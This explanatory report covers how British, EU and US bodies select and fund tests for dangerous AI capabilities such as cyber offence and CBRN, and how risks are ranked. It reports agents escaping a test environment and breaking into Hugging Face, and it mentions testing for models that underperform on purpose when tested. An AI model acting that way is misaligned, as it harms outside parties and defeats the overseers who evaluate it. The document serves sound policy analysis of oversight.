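# How governments choose and fund tests for dangerous AI capabilities before an emergency

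## What it means for a government to test for a danger in advance

Since 2023, several governments have paid for tests of whether artificial intelligence could help someone cause serious harm. The tests concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Officials sort the harms into broad classes called risk domains, such as offensive cyber (breaking into or damaging computer systems) and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). An evaluation, or test, is a structured examination of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do.

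Most public safety testing starts from a record of accidents. Engineers base car crash tests, for example, on decades of real collisions. A test for AI help with a dangerous pathogen has to be written without such a record, because there has been no AI-assisted outbreak and the test is meant to be ready before one happens.

### Three public testing bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its staff test leading models before and after release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri observe in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill.

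The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began under the Biden administration as the AI Safety Institute (FedScoop, *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*), and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, and it gets models through voluntary agreements with developers. It was renamed again in late 2026, as the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows. An executive order that September had told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026).

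The EU AI Office, which the European Commission founded by a decision of January 2024, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 92*, the Act's clause on evaluations, allows the office to test a model when a company's documents leave its compliance in doubt, or to investigate risks on a European scale. It also allows the Commission to demand access to the model, including its source code. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The largest fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

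### One exercise, step by step

In an invented example, testers set up a practice server with no internet connection and put a short string of text, the flag, in a folder that an ordinary visitor cannot open. The server's login page has a type of flaw that security students learn to spot early. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) reports that the institute uses such "capture the flag" challenges extensively, partly because a computer can mark them by checking whether the model has submitted the right string.

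A language model cannot operate a server by itself, so testers wrap it in software, called scaffolding, that passes its commands to the server, returns the replies and lets the model correct its errors. Suppose the model gets ten separate attempts, each with a limited number of commands, and finds the flag in six. Twenty security students then try the same server for four hours each, and eight succeed. Their result is the human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same test. Without it, testers could not judge whether six out of ten is impressive. What the baseline shows depends on whether the students had a search engine, whether anyone paid them to do well, and how closely their skill resembles that of the attacker the testers have in mind.

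Six successes in ten attempts show that the model can find and use this fault under these conditions. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 26 to 88 per cent. The exact rate matters little to an attacker who can retry without penalty. If it is 60 per cent and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for an attacker who has only one attempt before an alarm goes off.

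The result of this exercise supports only limited conclusions. The AI Security Institute found that performance can differ greatly from one kind of cyber task to another, so a poor score on login pages is weak evidence about a model's ability to analyse malicious software. A model may also fail because of clumsy scaffolding. The practice server, moreover, has no staff watching for intruders. A cyber range, a simulated computer network on which testers can try out attack and defence, is closer to a real company's network but costs more. If every leading model one day finds the flag ten times out of ten, the exercise will be saturated, meaning that it can no longer be used to distinguish between models or measure further progress.

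The exercise also doesn't test people working with the model, and many attackers would use one as an assistant. For them, what matters is uplift, or how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. An uplift study measures this by comparing people working with and without the system. If a second group of students had the model's help and 13 of 20 found the flag, against 8 of 20 without it, the apparent uplift would be 25 percentage points, though with groups this small, chance could account for much of the gap. Such studies are slow and costly. The AI Security Institute uses them to learn what level of capability should cause concern, and then tracks that capability with cheaper automated tests.

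### Can it, would it, do the safeguards hold, and does harm follow?

The capture-the-flag score bears on whether a model can break in. People often read it as an answer to three other questions as well.

Whether a model would break into other people's computers without being asked depends on its tendencies, and a highly capable model might not do it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act through software over many steps) escaped their environment during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) puts the number of agents involved at more than 700. A test score from an isolated server would have shown that the models had the skill, but not whether they would use it on an outside company.

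Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters on top. Testers can measure how much effort it takes to get around these safeguards, but the safeguards can also hide what a model is able to do. If the public version of a model refuses to attempt the login exercise, it scores zero even if it has the ability to complete it. Testers therefore want to see the model with its safeguards off. The AI Security Institute asks developers for a version trained only to be helpful, alongside the one meant for the public. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports that developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. However, a high score with the safeguards off does not show that the public can use the capability.

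Whether a dangerous capability leads to harm depends heavily on conditions outside the AI model. A bank may already have fixed the flaw that the model can exploit, or a would-be poisoner may have good instructions but no laboratory. Testers therefore need a threat model, which describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, and where an AI system would help. The AI Security Institute holds that without one, nobody can turn test results into assessments of risk. Threat models also support thresholds, which are capability levels, set in advance, that are meant to trigger a stated response, such as stronger safeguards or a delayed release.

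### A fixed budget and nothing to copy

No government can ask all four questions about every danger. The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and lists just over 100 technical staff. The European Commission's *European AI Office* puts that office's staff at more than 125, but this includes lawyers, economists and administrators, and only one of the office's six units is dedicated to AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead.

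The most informative tests are also the slowest. In its 2024 plan, the AI Security Institute allowed one to two weeks for a light round of automated tests, including reporting, and several weeks for a full round in which specialists probe the model by hand. Specialists usually try each scenario only once. Managers cannot freely move them between domains, since a virologist cannot build a cyber range. In practice, testing one domain thoroughly means testing another lightly or not at all.

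Past disasters would normally help governments choose what to test for, by showing how often a harm occurs and which step made it possible. The lack of such disasters with AI could mean that the danger is small, that models are not yet good enough, or that nobody with bad intentions has tried. Governments instead have to consider the value of information, which is how much learning a test's result before deciding is expected to improve the decision, and lead time, which is the time needed to build the test, run it and act on the result. Even an accurate test is worthless if its result comes too late for anyone to use.

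### Three meanings of "in advance"

Early testing can mean testing before the capability appears, before a model's release, or before the first serious harm, and these make different demands.

Today's models will fail a test written for a capability they don't yet have. Even so, the test has to show officials how far off the danger is. The AI Security Institute suggests giving partial credit or splitting a hard task into milestones. On the practice server, a model could earn one point for finding the faulty login page, another for getting past it, and a third for retrieving the flag. If successive models go from one point to two, a government has some warning before any of them reaches three. But a test that every model fails may be broken. It helps to have skilled people try the task too, because if they complete it, it is at least possible.

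Testing before release depends on access and time. Developers hand over a model close to its launch, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) designs, reviews and approves its experiments and drafts of its report before it receives the model. Access is the weaker point for a body without legal powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite press reports that in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access resumed after 17 days. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that British ministers have never confirmed a general loss of access. The UK government announced safety plans that October, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that they contained no new regulatory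 power and no obligation on developers. The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers, but Article 92 does not require it to evaluate every model before launch. The office began in late August 2026 with written requests for information, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes an evaluation of the model as a later step if the answers are inadequate.

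"Before the first serious harm" is the loosest of the three, and it allows tests after release. Those tests are necessary because a model can gain abilities when its developer connects it to a web browser or when outsiders find better scaffolding, and because some models reach the public without any government having seen them. CAISI, for example, published an assessment of GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai had released the model in June 2026 for anyone to download. Harm can also come before release, as when a developer's own testing led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

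### Why the public should pay, and why perhaps it should not

The economic argument is that much of the benefit of a test goes to people who did not pay for it. Suppose a test costs £2 million and would avert £10 million of expected harm, of which £1 million would fall on the developer. The developer would lose £1 million by running the test, even though the country as a whole would gain. Testing tools also benefit people who did not pay for them. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for writing and running evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it.

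Developers also have a conflict of interest when they judge their own models, because a bad result may delay a product. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds that the conflict extends to the choice of which risks to test for, which is harder for an outsider to notice than a flattering score. Government testers face pressures too, so their independence is a matter of degree. AISI needs the goodwill of the companies whose models it examines, and CAISI's duties, according to NIST, include guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Neither fact shows that anyone has distorted a result.

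A realistic threat model may draw on secret intelligence about particular groups and their methods, or on weapons details that no government would give to a company. CAISI's agreements with developers provide for testing in classified settings, with evaluators from across the government taking part.

One objection to government testing is that developers know their models best and already test them. They can examine a model throughout its training, while an outside body may get only a few weeks. They know which prompts and tools bring out its best performance, and they can fix the problems they find. The AI Security Institute concedes much of this when it asks for regular discussions with a company's technical teams and for internal test results to check its work against. In 2024 it also considered the science too immature for an outside evaluation to certify a model as safe. If the only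 problem is that developers test too little, a law could make them test more at their own expense. The EU has partly done this. According to ECO, Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told reporters that the AI Act requires companies with very capable models to bring in external experts.

The objection is a good argument against paying officials to repeat what companies already do, but a weaker one for leaving testing to the companies. Virkkunen also said that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Knowing a model well does not give a developer classified information about who might misuse it. And even if the law requires companies to test, someone outside the company must be able to judge whether the tests were any good.

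After comparing nine auditing regimes in other industries, Stein and Gandhi (2024) propose in *Public vs Private Bodies* that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms, under public oversight, could run tests that don't require this access and audit companies' governance and security. Even then, Stein and Gandhi expect that a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US might need hundreds of public employees for the work.

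## Which domains governments have chosen, and by what criteria

Britain, the EU and the United States have each published a list of AI dangers to test for, and all three lists include cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Britain and the EU also list loss of human control over AI systems and the large-scale manipulation of people. They give less priority to bias against social groups, which the British institute tested for only in its first months and the EU mostly leaves to developers. None of the lists ranks the dangers numerically, so the only evidence of why they were chosen is what officials and drafters wrote about them.

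### The British list from 2024 to 2026

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the British institute in 2023, wanted it to explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. By February 2024 it had about two dozen researchers and had to choose which risks to work on. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, consulted companies and academics and chose four areas. In misuse, it chose chemical and biological capabilities and offensive cyber. In societal impacts, it planned to measure how AI affects the people who use it. In autonomous systems, it would test whether a model could copy itself online, deceive people or build a model more capable than itself. The fourth area was testing developers' safeguards.

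The institute included a risk in this first scope only if it was "significant and plausible" and if the institute's staff or a partner understood it. The expertise requirement reflects the tester's abilities rather than the danger itself. The institute was open about this, acknowledging that there were other risks and planning to build the capacity to work on them over time.

The institute's scope changed when it was renamed in February 2025. The UK technology department announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images.

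Three months later, the AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda*, which covers six risk domains. Two are cyber misuse and criminal misuse. Dual-use science covers models with advanced scientific skills that someone could use to cause harm, and autonomous systems covers models that act harmfully without proper human oversight. Societal resilience covers the effects of AI spreading through the economy and public life, and human influence covers manipulation and deception. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, which runs to late October 2026, lists no later agenda, and its 2026 posts still cover cyber, chemistry and biology, fraud, human influence and the effects of AI on work.

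### The three factors, applied to cyber and to societal resilience

The institute names three factors that it weighs when it sets priorities:

- whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security;
- whether the most advanced AI capabilities make the risk particularly worse;
- whether a government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver the solutions.

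The agenda presents these factors as examples, so there may be others, and it does not weight them. It also does not show how each domain fared, but it describes the domains in enough detail for a reader to try applying the factors.

Cyber rates highly on severity. The institute is concerned about attacks on critical national infrastructure and about criminals running profitable attacks on a larger scale. techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a summary by the technology trade body, refers to recent assessments that give a rough qualitative ranking, placing AI-enhanced cyberattacks among the threats most likely to have a high impact in the immediate future.

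Performance on cyber tasks also depends heavily on how advanced the model is. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks. It also found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing the newest models therefore gives governments some notice of the cyber capabilities that will soon be freely available.

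The case for government testing is less clear in cyber security. The institute can draw on the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the state's technical authority in the field. But private security firms are skilled too, and the institute has worked with one, Trail of Bits, since before its first summit. A public body mainly adds access to intelligence and to unreleased models.

Societal resilience is a weaker candidate. The AI Security Institute added it as a new activity for 2025, to track risks such as overreliance on AI, markets made unstable by many interacting AI agents, and threats to the economy from changes in the labour market. These harms could be very widespread, but few of them look like threats to national security. The institute's agenda words its criterion in two ways. One passage refers to severe and widespread harm *or* threats to national security, while the passage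 introducing the six domains refers to harm *and* such threats. Societal resilience easily meets the first criterion but is harder to fit under the second.

Overreliance does worse on the second factor because it depends on how many people use AI and for what. An old, cheap model in a million offices might do more damage than the newest model in a few hundred. On the third factor, a government institute can get help from other departments, but universities, regulators and statistical offices also study how people adopt new technology. The institute proposes interviews, case studies, field observation and usage data. These could be worth funding, but officials could not use them to learn about a particular model before its release.

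A domain can evidently get onto the list without doing well on all three factors, so the choice depends a good deal on the institute's judgement. There are no scores for a reader to dispute.

### Four risks that developers in the EU must assess

The EU's list is meant mainly for developers. Under the AI Act, companies with the most advanced general-purpose models must assess "systemic" risks, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives them a recognised way to do so. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

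The independent experts who drafted that chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, gave companies two tasks. A company must always assess four specified risks, and it must also follow a set process to look for others. The appendix with the list, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines the four as follows:

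- **CBRN:** enabling attacks or accidents that involve such weapons or materials.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

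The EU criteria are more explicit than the British ones. A systemic risk must have three characteristics. It is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models; it has a significant impact on the EU market; and that impact can spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on a model. Six other characteristics count towards classifying a risk as systemic but are not required. The risk may grow with a model's capabilities or with its number of users. It may also develop faster than anyone can respond, set off other risks, be hard or impossible to reverse, or allow a few people to do disproportionate harm.

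An engineered pandemic would have most of these characteristics, because a small group could start it and nobody could reverse it. But the drafters do not show this reasoning for any of their four risks. They also took "international approaches" into account, as the AI Act required, so the agreement between their list and the earlier British one is weaker evidence that both are right.

When a company searches for other risks, it must consider examples that include discrimination, privacy, the environment and economic security. It then decides which of them are systemic for its model. The company can easily argue that discrimination is not, because a small, old model can also give biased advice, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities.

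The chairs and vice-chairs of the drafting groups worried that the list would become outdated. They asked the Commission to review it regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also asked for a foresight unit at the EU AI Office, whose staff faced so many urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to track advances in frontier AI. In September 2026 the Commission was still offering companies the July 2025 text, and the AI Office had put work on testing for such risks out to tender.

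### The American remit

CAISI got its present domains in two steps. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the renamed centre, which the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". In remarks quoted by CIO Dive, he complained that national security had long served as a cover for censorship and regulation. He still wanted the centre to look for vulnerabilities and threats in both American and foreign systems.

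Seven weeks later, the White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It calls on CAISI to work with developers to evaluate the national security risks of frontier models, such as cyber and CBRNE (CBRN plus explosives) risks, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, notes that CAISI is to lead this work with agencies that specialise in those fields. The plan also gives CAISI tasks that have no British or European equivalent. CAISI is to examine the risks of using adversaries' AI in American infrastructure and check how closely Chinese models follow the Communist Party's talking points.

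Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, saw in the new name a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The choice of domains changed less than that suggests. The law firm Steptoe pointed out that the plan has passages on AI control, interpretability, cyber and CBRNE that any AI safety researcher would recognise, even though Vice President Vance had told the Paris summit that February that he was not there to talk about AI safety. The plan lists its risks as examples and sets no criteria for adding new ones, so outsiders have less basis for challenging its choices than they do with the British and European documents.

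The table compares the three lists as of October 2026. The British column draws on the AI Security Institute, the European column on the text posted by the Future of Life Institute, and the American column on the White House plan.

| Domain | UK AISI | EU Code of Practice | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Separate domain | Always assessed | Named |
| CBRN | Chemical and biological risks, mainly under dual-use science | Always assessed | Named, with explosives |
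| Loss of control | Separate domain (autonomous systems) | Always assessed | A research topic in the plan, but not a named testing priority |
| Manipulation | Separate domain (human influence) | Always assessed | Only foreign influence through adversaries' AI |
| Fraud and other crime | Separate domain (criminal misuse) | Developer considers illegal content | Not named |
| Social and economic disruption | Separate domain (societal resilience) | Developer considers | Not named |
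| Bias and discrimination | Outside the institute's focus since February 2025 | Developer considers | Only Communist Party talking points in Chinese models |

In practice the British and American bodies overlap most on cyber. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

### Why cyber and CBRN recur

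The simplest reason governments test for biological and cyber capabilities is severity. A few people with a pathogen, or with access to a power grid's control systems, could harm a great many others. Governments already treat both as threats to the state, so ministers don't have to explain why a national testing body examines them.

Governments also employed experts in these fields long before frontier models existed. UK AISI works with the NCSC on cyber and with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on dual-use science. The laboratory's site at Porton Down has studied chemical weapons since the First World War. These bodies can supply threat intelligence, secure premises and people who know what an attacker finds difficult. They also issue warnings. *Our First Year* recalls that, around the time the institute was founded, the NCSC was warning that AI would almost certainly make cyberattacks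 more numerous and more damaging within two years. The new institute had only a handful of staff and depended on the NCSC, so it could hardly ignore that warning.

Existing literature on threats also makes the work easier. For the AI Safety Institute's early research, experts at Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into stages and then into separate tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or smuggling data out, and compared language models' performance on each task with that of experts. In biology, testers can use textbook questions with known answers. The institute tested models dating from 2021 to 2023 on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent. These scores are weak evidence of whether anyone could make a weapon, but they gave the institute a trend to report within months of opening. By contrast, nobody has described in comparable detail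 how interacting AI agents would bring down a financial market.

A large literature on a risk is not enough by itself for governments to choose it as a domain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 countries support, covers deepfakes alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. None of the three lists has a separate domain for deepfakes, although UK AISI's criminal misuse team works on AI-made abuse images.

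### Do funders choose what they can already measure?

A sceptic could argue that governments choose domains for convenience. Officials hire the experts they can find, the experts write tests in their own field, and officials use the results to justify hiring more of them. On this view, cyber tops every list because a computer can score a capture-the-flag exercise, while dangers that are harder to score never get funded.

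There is some evidence for this. In 2024 the British institute openly made expertise a condition for what it would test. By May 2025 it had more than 80 automated cyber evaluations, while it acknowledged that its tests for criminal misuse used only text, measured only whether a model complied, and made each request once. In the first ten months of 2026 it also posted at least seven pieces on models' cyber capabilities and two under the heading of chemistry and biology, though secrecy probably explains part of that gap.

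Expert opinion cannot settle the matter. For its *Expert Survey*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked 53 specialists to rate areas of AI reliability and security research from a list of 105. Tests of CBRN and cyber capabilities ranked among the most promising. But the specialists rated each area on tractability as well as importance, so a high rank may partly reflect how easy the work is. The survey also ranks areas of research rather than dangers.

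Britain kept loss of control among its test domains and dropped bias, even though bias was easier to measure, so measurability did not decide the choice. The AI Safety Institute already had a working bias test, in which a language model gave career advice to invented teenagers. When told that a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the parents were less affluent. The test was cheap and easy to repeat, and it produced a clear number, yet a year later the government took bias out of the institute's focus.

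Both the British and the European lists include loss of control, even though the tests for it are immature. The AI Security Institute was still looking for ways to tell whether a model deliberately underperforms when it detects a test, and to catch very rare behaviour. It began working on societal resilience when, by its own account, nobody knew how fast critical sectors would adopt AI.

The worry is therefore more justified about how deeply governments test a domain than about whether they choose it. Cyber seems to have had a head start because tests and experts already existed, and other domains have not caught up. Political judgement about what counts as a security matter better explains which domains are on the list, and the removal of bias is the clearest example.

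### The dispute over bias

Kyle (2025) explained the new focus in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, that the public expected an organisation like the institute to deal with the most serious risks, and that the country could not benefit from AI unless it kept those risks down. He added that his department was still addressing bias through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports solutions to bias and discrimination.

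Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned". The government had promised to tackle a range of harms through its own AI institute, and he could not see whether it still had a plan for them. He also thought that neglecting bias could turn people against AI, after scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact rejected the idea that security competes with openness. UKTN (2025) quotes him as calling it "simply incorrect" to leave transparency and bias out of making AI safe.

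Both sides overstated their case about how much had changed. In 2024 the institute presented its bias tests as one of three case studies and was expanding its work on societal impacts. Yet Kyle claimed that its work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. A critic quoted by UKAuthority feared for research into the effects of AI on inequality, jobs and the environment. Three months later the institute's agenda did include the labour market, under societal resilience, but its list of large-scale risks omitted inequality and the environment.

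The best argument for leaving bias out, which Kyle does not make in his letter, is that testing the newest models before release would not have caught the best-known cases. The scandals over welfare debts in Australia and childcare benefits in the Netherlands severely harmed many people, but they involved data matching and risk scoring by government agencies, not frontier models. Bias of that kind does badly on the institute's second factor.

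This still does not fully answer Birtwistle. In its own experiments, the institute found bias in language models and saw newer image models produce better pictures with the same stereotypes. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports remedies, but it does not have a public body examine each important new model. Britain had begun to do this kind of checking but gave it up without naming a successor.

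Critics also disagreed about the motive for the change and about what the institute should have become. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) attributes the change to alignment with new American priorities. The timing fits but does not prove the motive. Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration that same week, but the United States did not rename its own institute until June. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear AI for military use before it was ready, and wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. The government had announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day as the new name. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, Bhatti argued in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion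 Global AI Solutions* that even the remaining focus on risk was too narrow, and that the institute should have helped people to adopt AI.

### What outsiders cannot check

The agenda gives no budget or headcount for any domain, so nobody outside government can use it to compare what the institute spends on cyber with what it spends on biology. It also omits all details of the work on dual-use science, for sound reasons. Publishing a full set of biological tests would show an attacker which steps specialists consider decisive, and the institute has kept its methods confidential since 2024 partly so that nobody can game the results. But the public then has to trust the institute's choices in the domain with perhaps the worst possible consequences, because outside biologists cannot tell whether it has picked the right pathogens or missed an easier route to the same harm.

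Some of the institute's work is public. A 2026 recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio*, describes a team that evaluates chemical and biological capabilities, analyses realistic pathways to harm and looks for weaknesses in safeguards. On 26 October 2026 the institute published two studies of biological AI tools. One tested whether filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open protein models makes them safer, and found that the filtering worked but that further training might undo it. The other examined whether AI coding agents can rebuild a published biological tool from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original would be less effective.

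## Methods for ranking dangers that have not yet happened

None of the three published lists of test domains ranks its dangers, but governments have ranked other unfamiliar dangers for years. They place national emergencies on a grid of likelihood and impact, calculate probabilities for terrorist attacks, and score lists of diseases. Researchers have also begun to poll experts about AI risks. Each of these methods can put dangers in the wrong order, for different reasons.

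### The grid in Britain's National Risk Register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July, is the public version of the internal National Security Risk Assessment. It covers 87 separate risks, from pandemics to power cuts, and eight linked scenarios.

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that, for the 2023 edition, a department or other public body owns and assesses each risk. The owner first writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. In guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials explain that without this common rule, they might compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. Owners must base the scenario on suitable evidence, such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent.

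The owner then scores the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and again for impact. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the likelihood bands:

| Score | Chance of the scenario occurring |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

The likelihood score covers five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, because those threats change faster. The most severe consequences determine the impact score, which covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, the economy and essential services. Experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies review the risks, and officials plot the scores on a grid of 25 boxes. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen, for example, scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, on the assumption that up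 to half the population falls ill.

The likelihood score applies only to the worst-case scenario. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method for health hazards, states that such scenarios do not predict what is most likely to happen. Milder versions may be far more common, and the grid does not show their combined harm.

Because the grid sorts risks into bands, it can also rank the smaller of two risks higher. Suppose, for illustration, that an impact score of 4 means 100 to 1,000 deaths. Danger A has a 4.9 per cent chance of happening and would kill 900 people. Danger B has a 5.1 per cent chance and would kill 110. Both score 4 for impact, but A scores 3 for likelihood and B scores 4, so an official who followed the grid would give priority to B. Yet the expected number of deaths (the chance multiplied by the toll) is about 44 for A and fewer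 than 6 for B.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes a similar case with two fuel leaks. One releases an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other releases ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top score for frequency, but each small spill would count as negligible, so the first leak would get only a medium rating overall. Yet it releases more than 52 pounds a week, five times as much as the second.

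The top of the impact scale is a particular problem for extreme dangers, because every danger above the catastrophic threshold gets the same impact score, however much worse it might be. In the 2026 grid, a pandemic from an unknown pathogen is in the same box as a failure of water infrastructure. These faults matter more if someone uses the grid to divide a testing budget than if officials use it only for a rough first sort, so that hospitals, water companies and councils can see which dangers need a plan.

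AI does not fit easily on the grid, which is for acute risks, meaning sudden events that last a limited time. The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, one that gradually erodes security, the economy or people's way of life, as climate change does. It assesses chronic risks separately from acute ones, in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 risks in seven themes. The technology and cyber security theme includes the effects of AI's use and capabilities, changes in cyber threats and growing reliance on digital platforms.

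The two documents overlap where a chronic risk makes an acute one worse, because owners of acute risks must provide evidence of such effects. The 2026 guide says AI can automate cyberattacks, make them faster and let less skilled people attempt them. Someone choosing what to test needs to know how much AI adds to an existing danger, but a single score for a cyberattack does not show how much of the risk comes from AI.

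Writing a reasonable worst case for AI is also hard without a precedent. The writer would need to know how much current models could help an attacker, and governments test models in large part to find that out.

Relying on one scenario is risky. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that Britain's planners had relied too much on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, and had concentrated on dealing with the impact of a disease rather than preventing its spread (summarised in NHS Providers, 2024). It recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios. The 2026 guide still uses reasonable worst cases, but for AI the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers a set of possible futures, because the technology's development is highly uncertain. A testing body could check whether a domain remains important in most of them. If it matters in only one, the case for an expensive test depends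 on how likely that future is.

### Calculating the risk of a deliberate attack

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to estimate the risk of biological attack in much more detail. A 2004 presidential directive required it to assess biological threats every two years to guide biodefence spending. The Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, produced the first assessment, which DHS completed in 2006.

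*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes the assessment, which covered 27 natural pathogens and a drug-resistant strain of anthrax. Analysts drew event trees, diagrams in which each path is a possible sequence of steps in an attack. Dozens of experts on biological weapons estimated the probability of steps such as terrorists choosing a particular target, choosing a particular pathogen and managing to acquire it. Computer models estimated how many people each attack would harm. Analysts then combined the probabilities with the estimates of harm to rank the pathogens.

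Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group has a 10 per cent chance of choosing a certain pathogen, a 5 per cent chance of choosing a certain city, a 20 per cent chance of obtaining the pathogen and a 30 per cent chance of releasing it successfully. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.03 per cent. If the attack would kill 100,000 people, this sequence adds 30 expected deaths to the pathogen's total.

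DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. The Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical and statistical mistakes, along with models that were far more detailed than the data could support. For example, Parnell and four other members of the review committee write that the disease models needed figures nobody had measured for any pathogen on the list, even anthrax. The results therefore looked more precise than the data allowed.

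They objected mainly that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions like earthquakes or reactor failures. Unlike an earthquake, terrorists can look at a country's defences and choose a target or weapon that avoids them.

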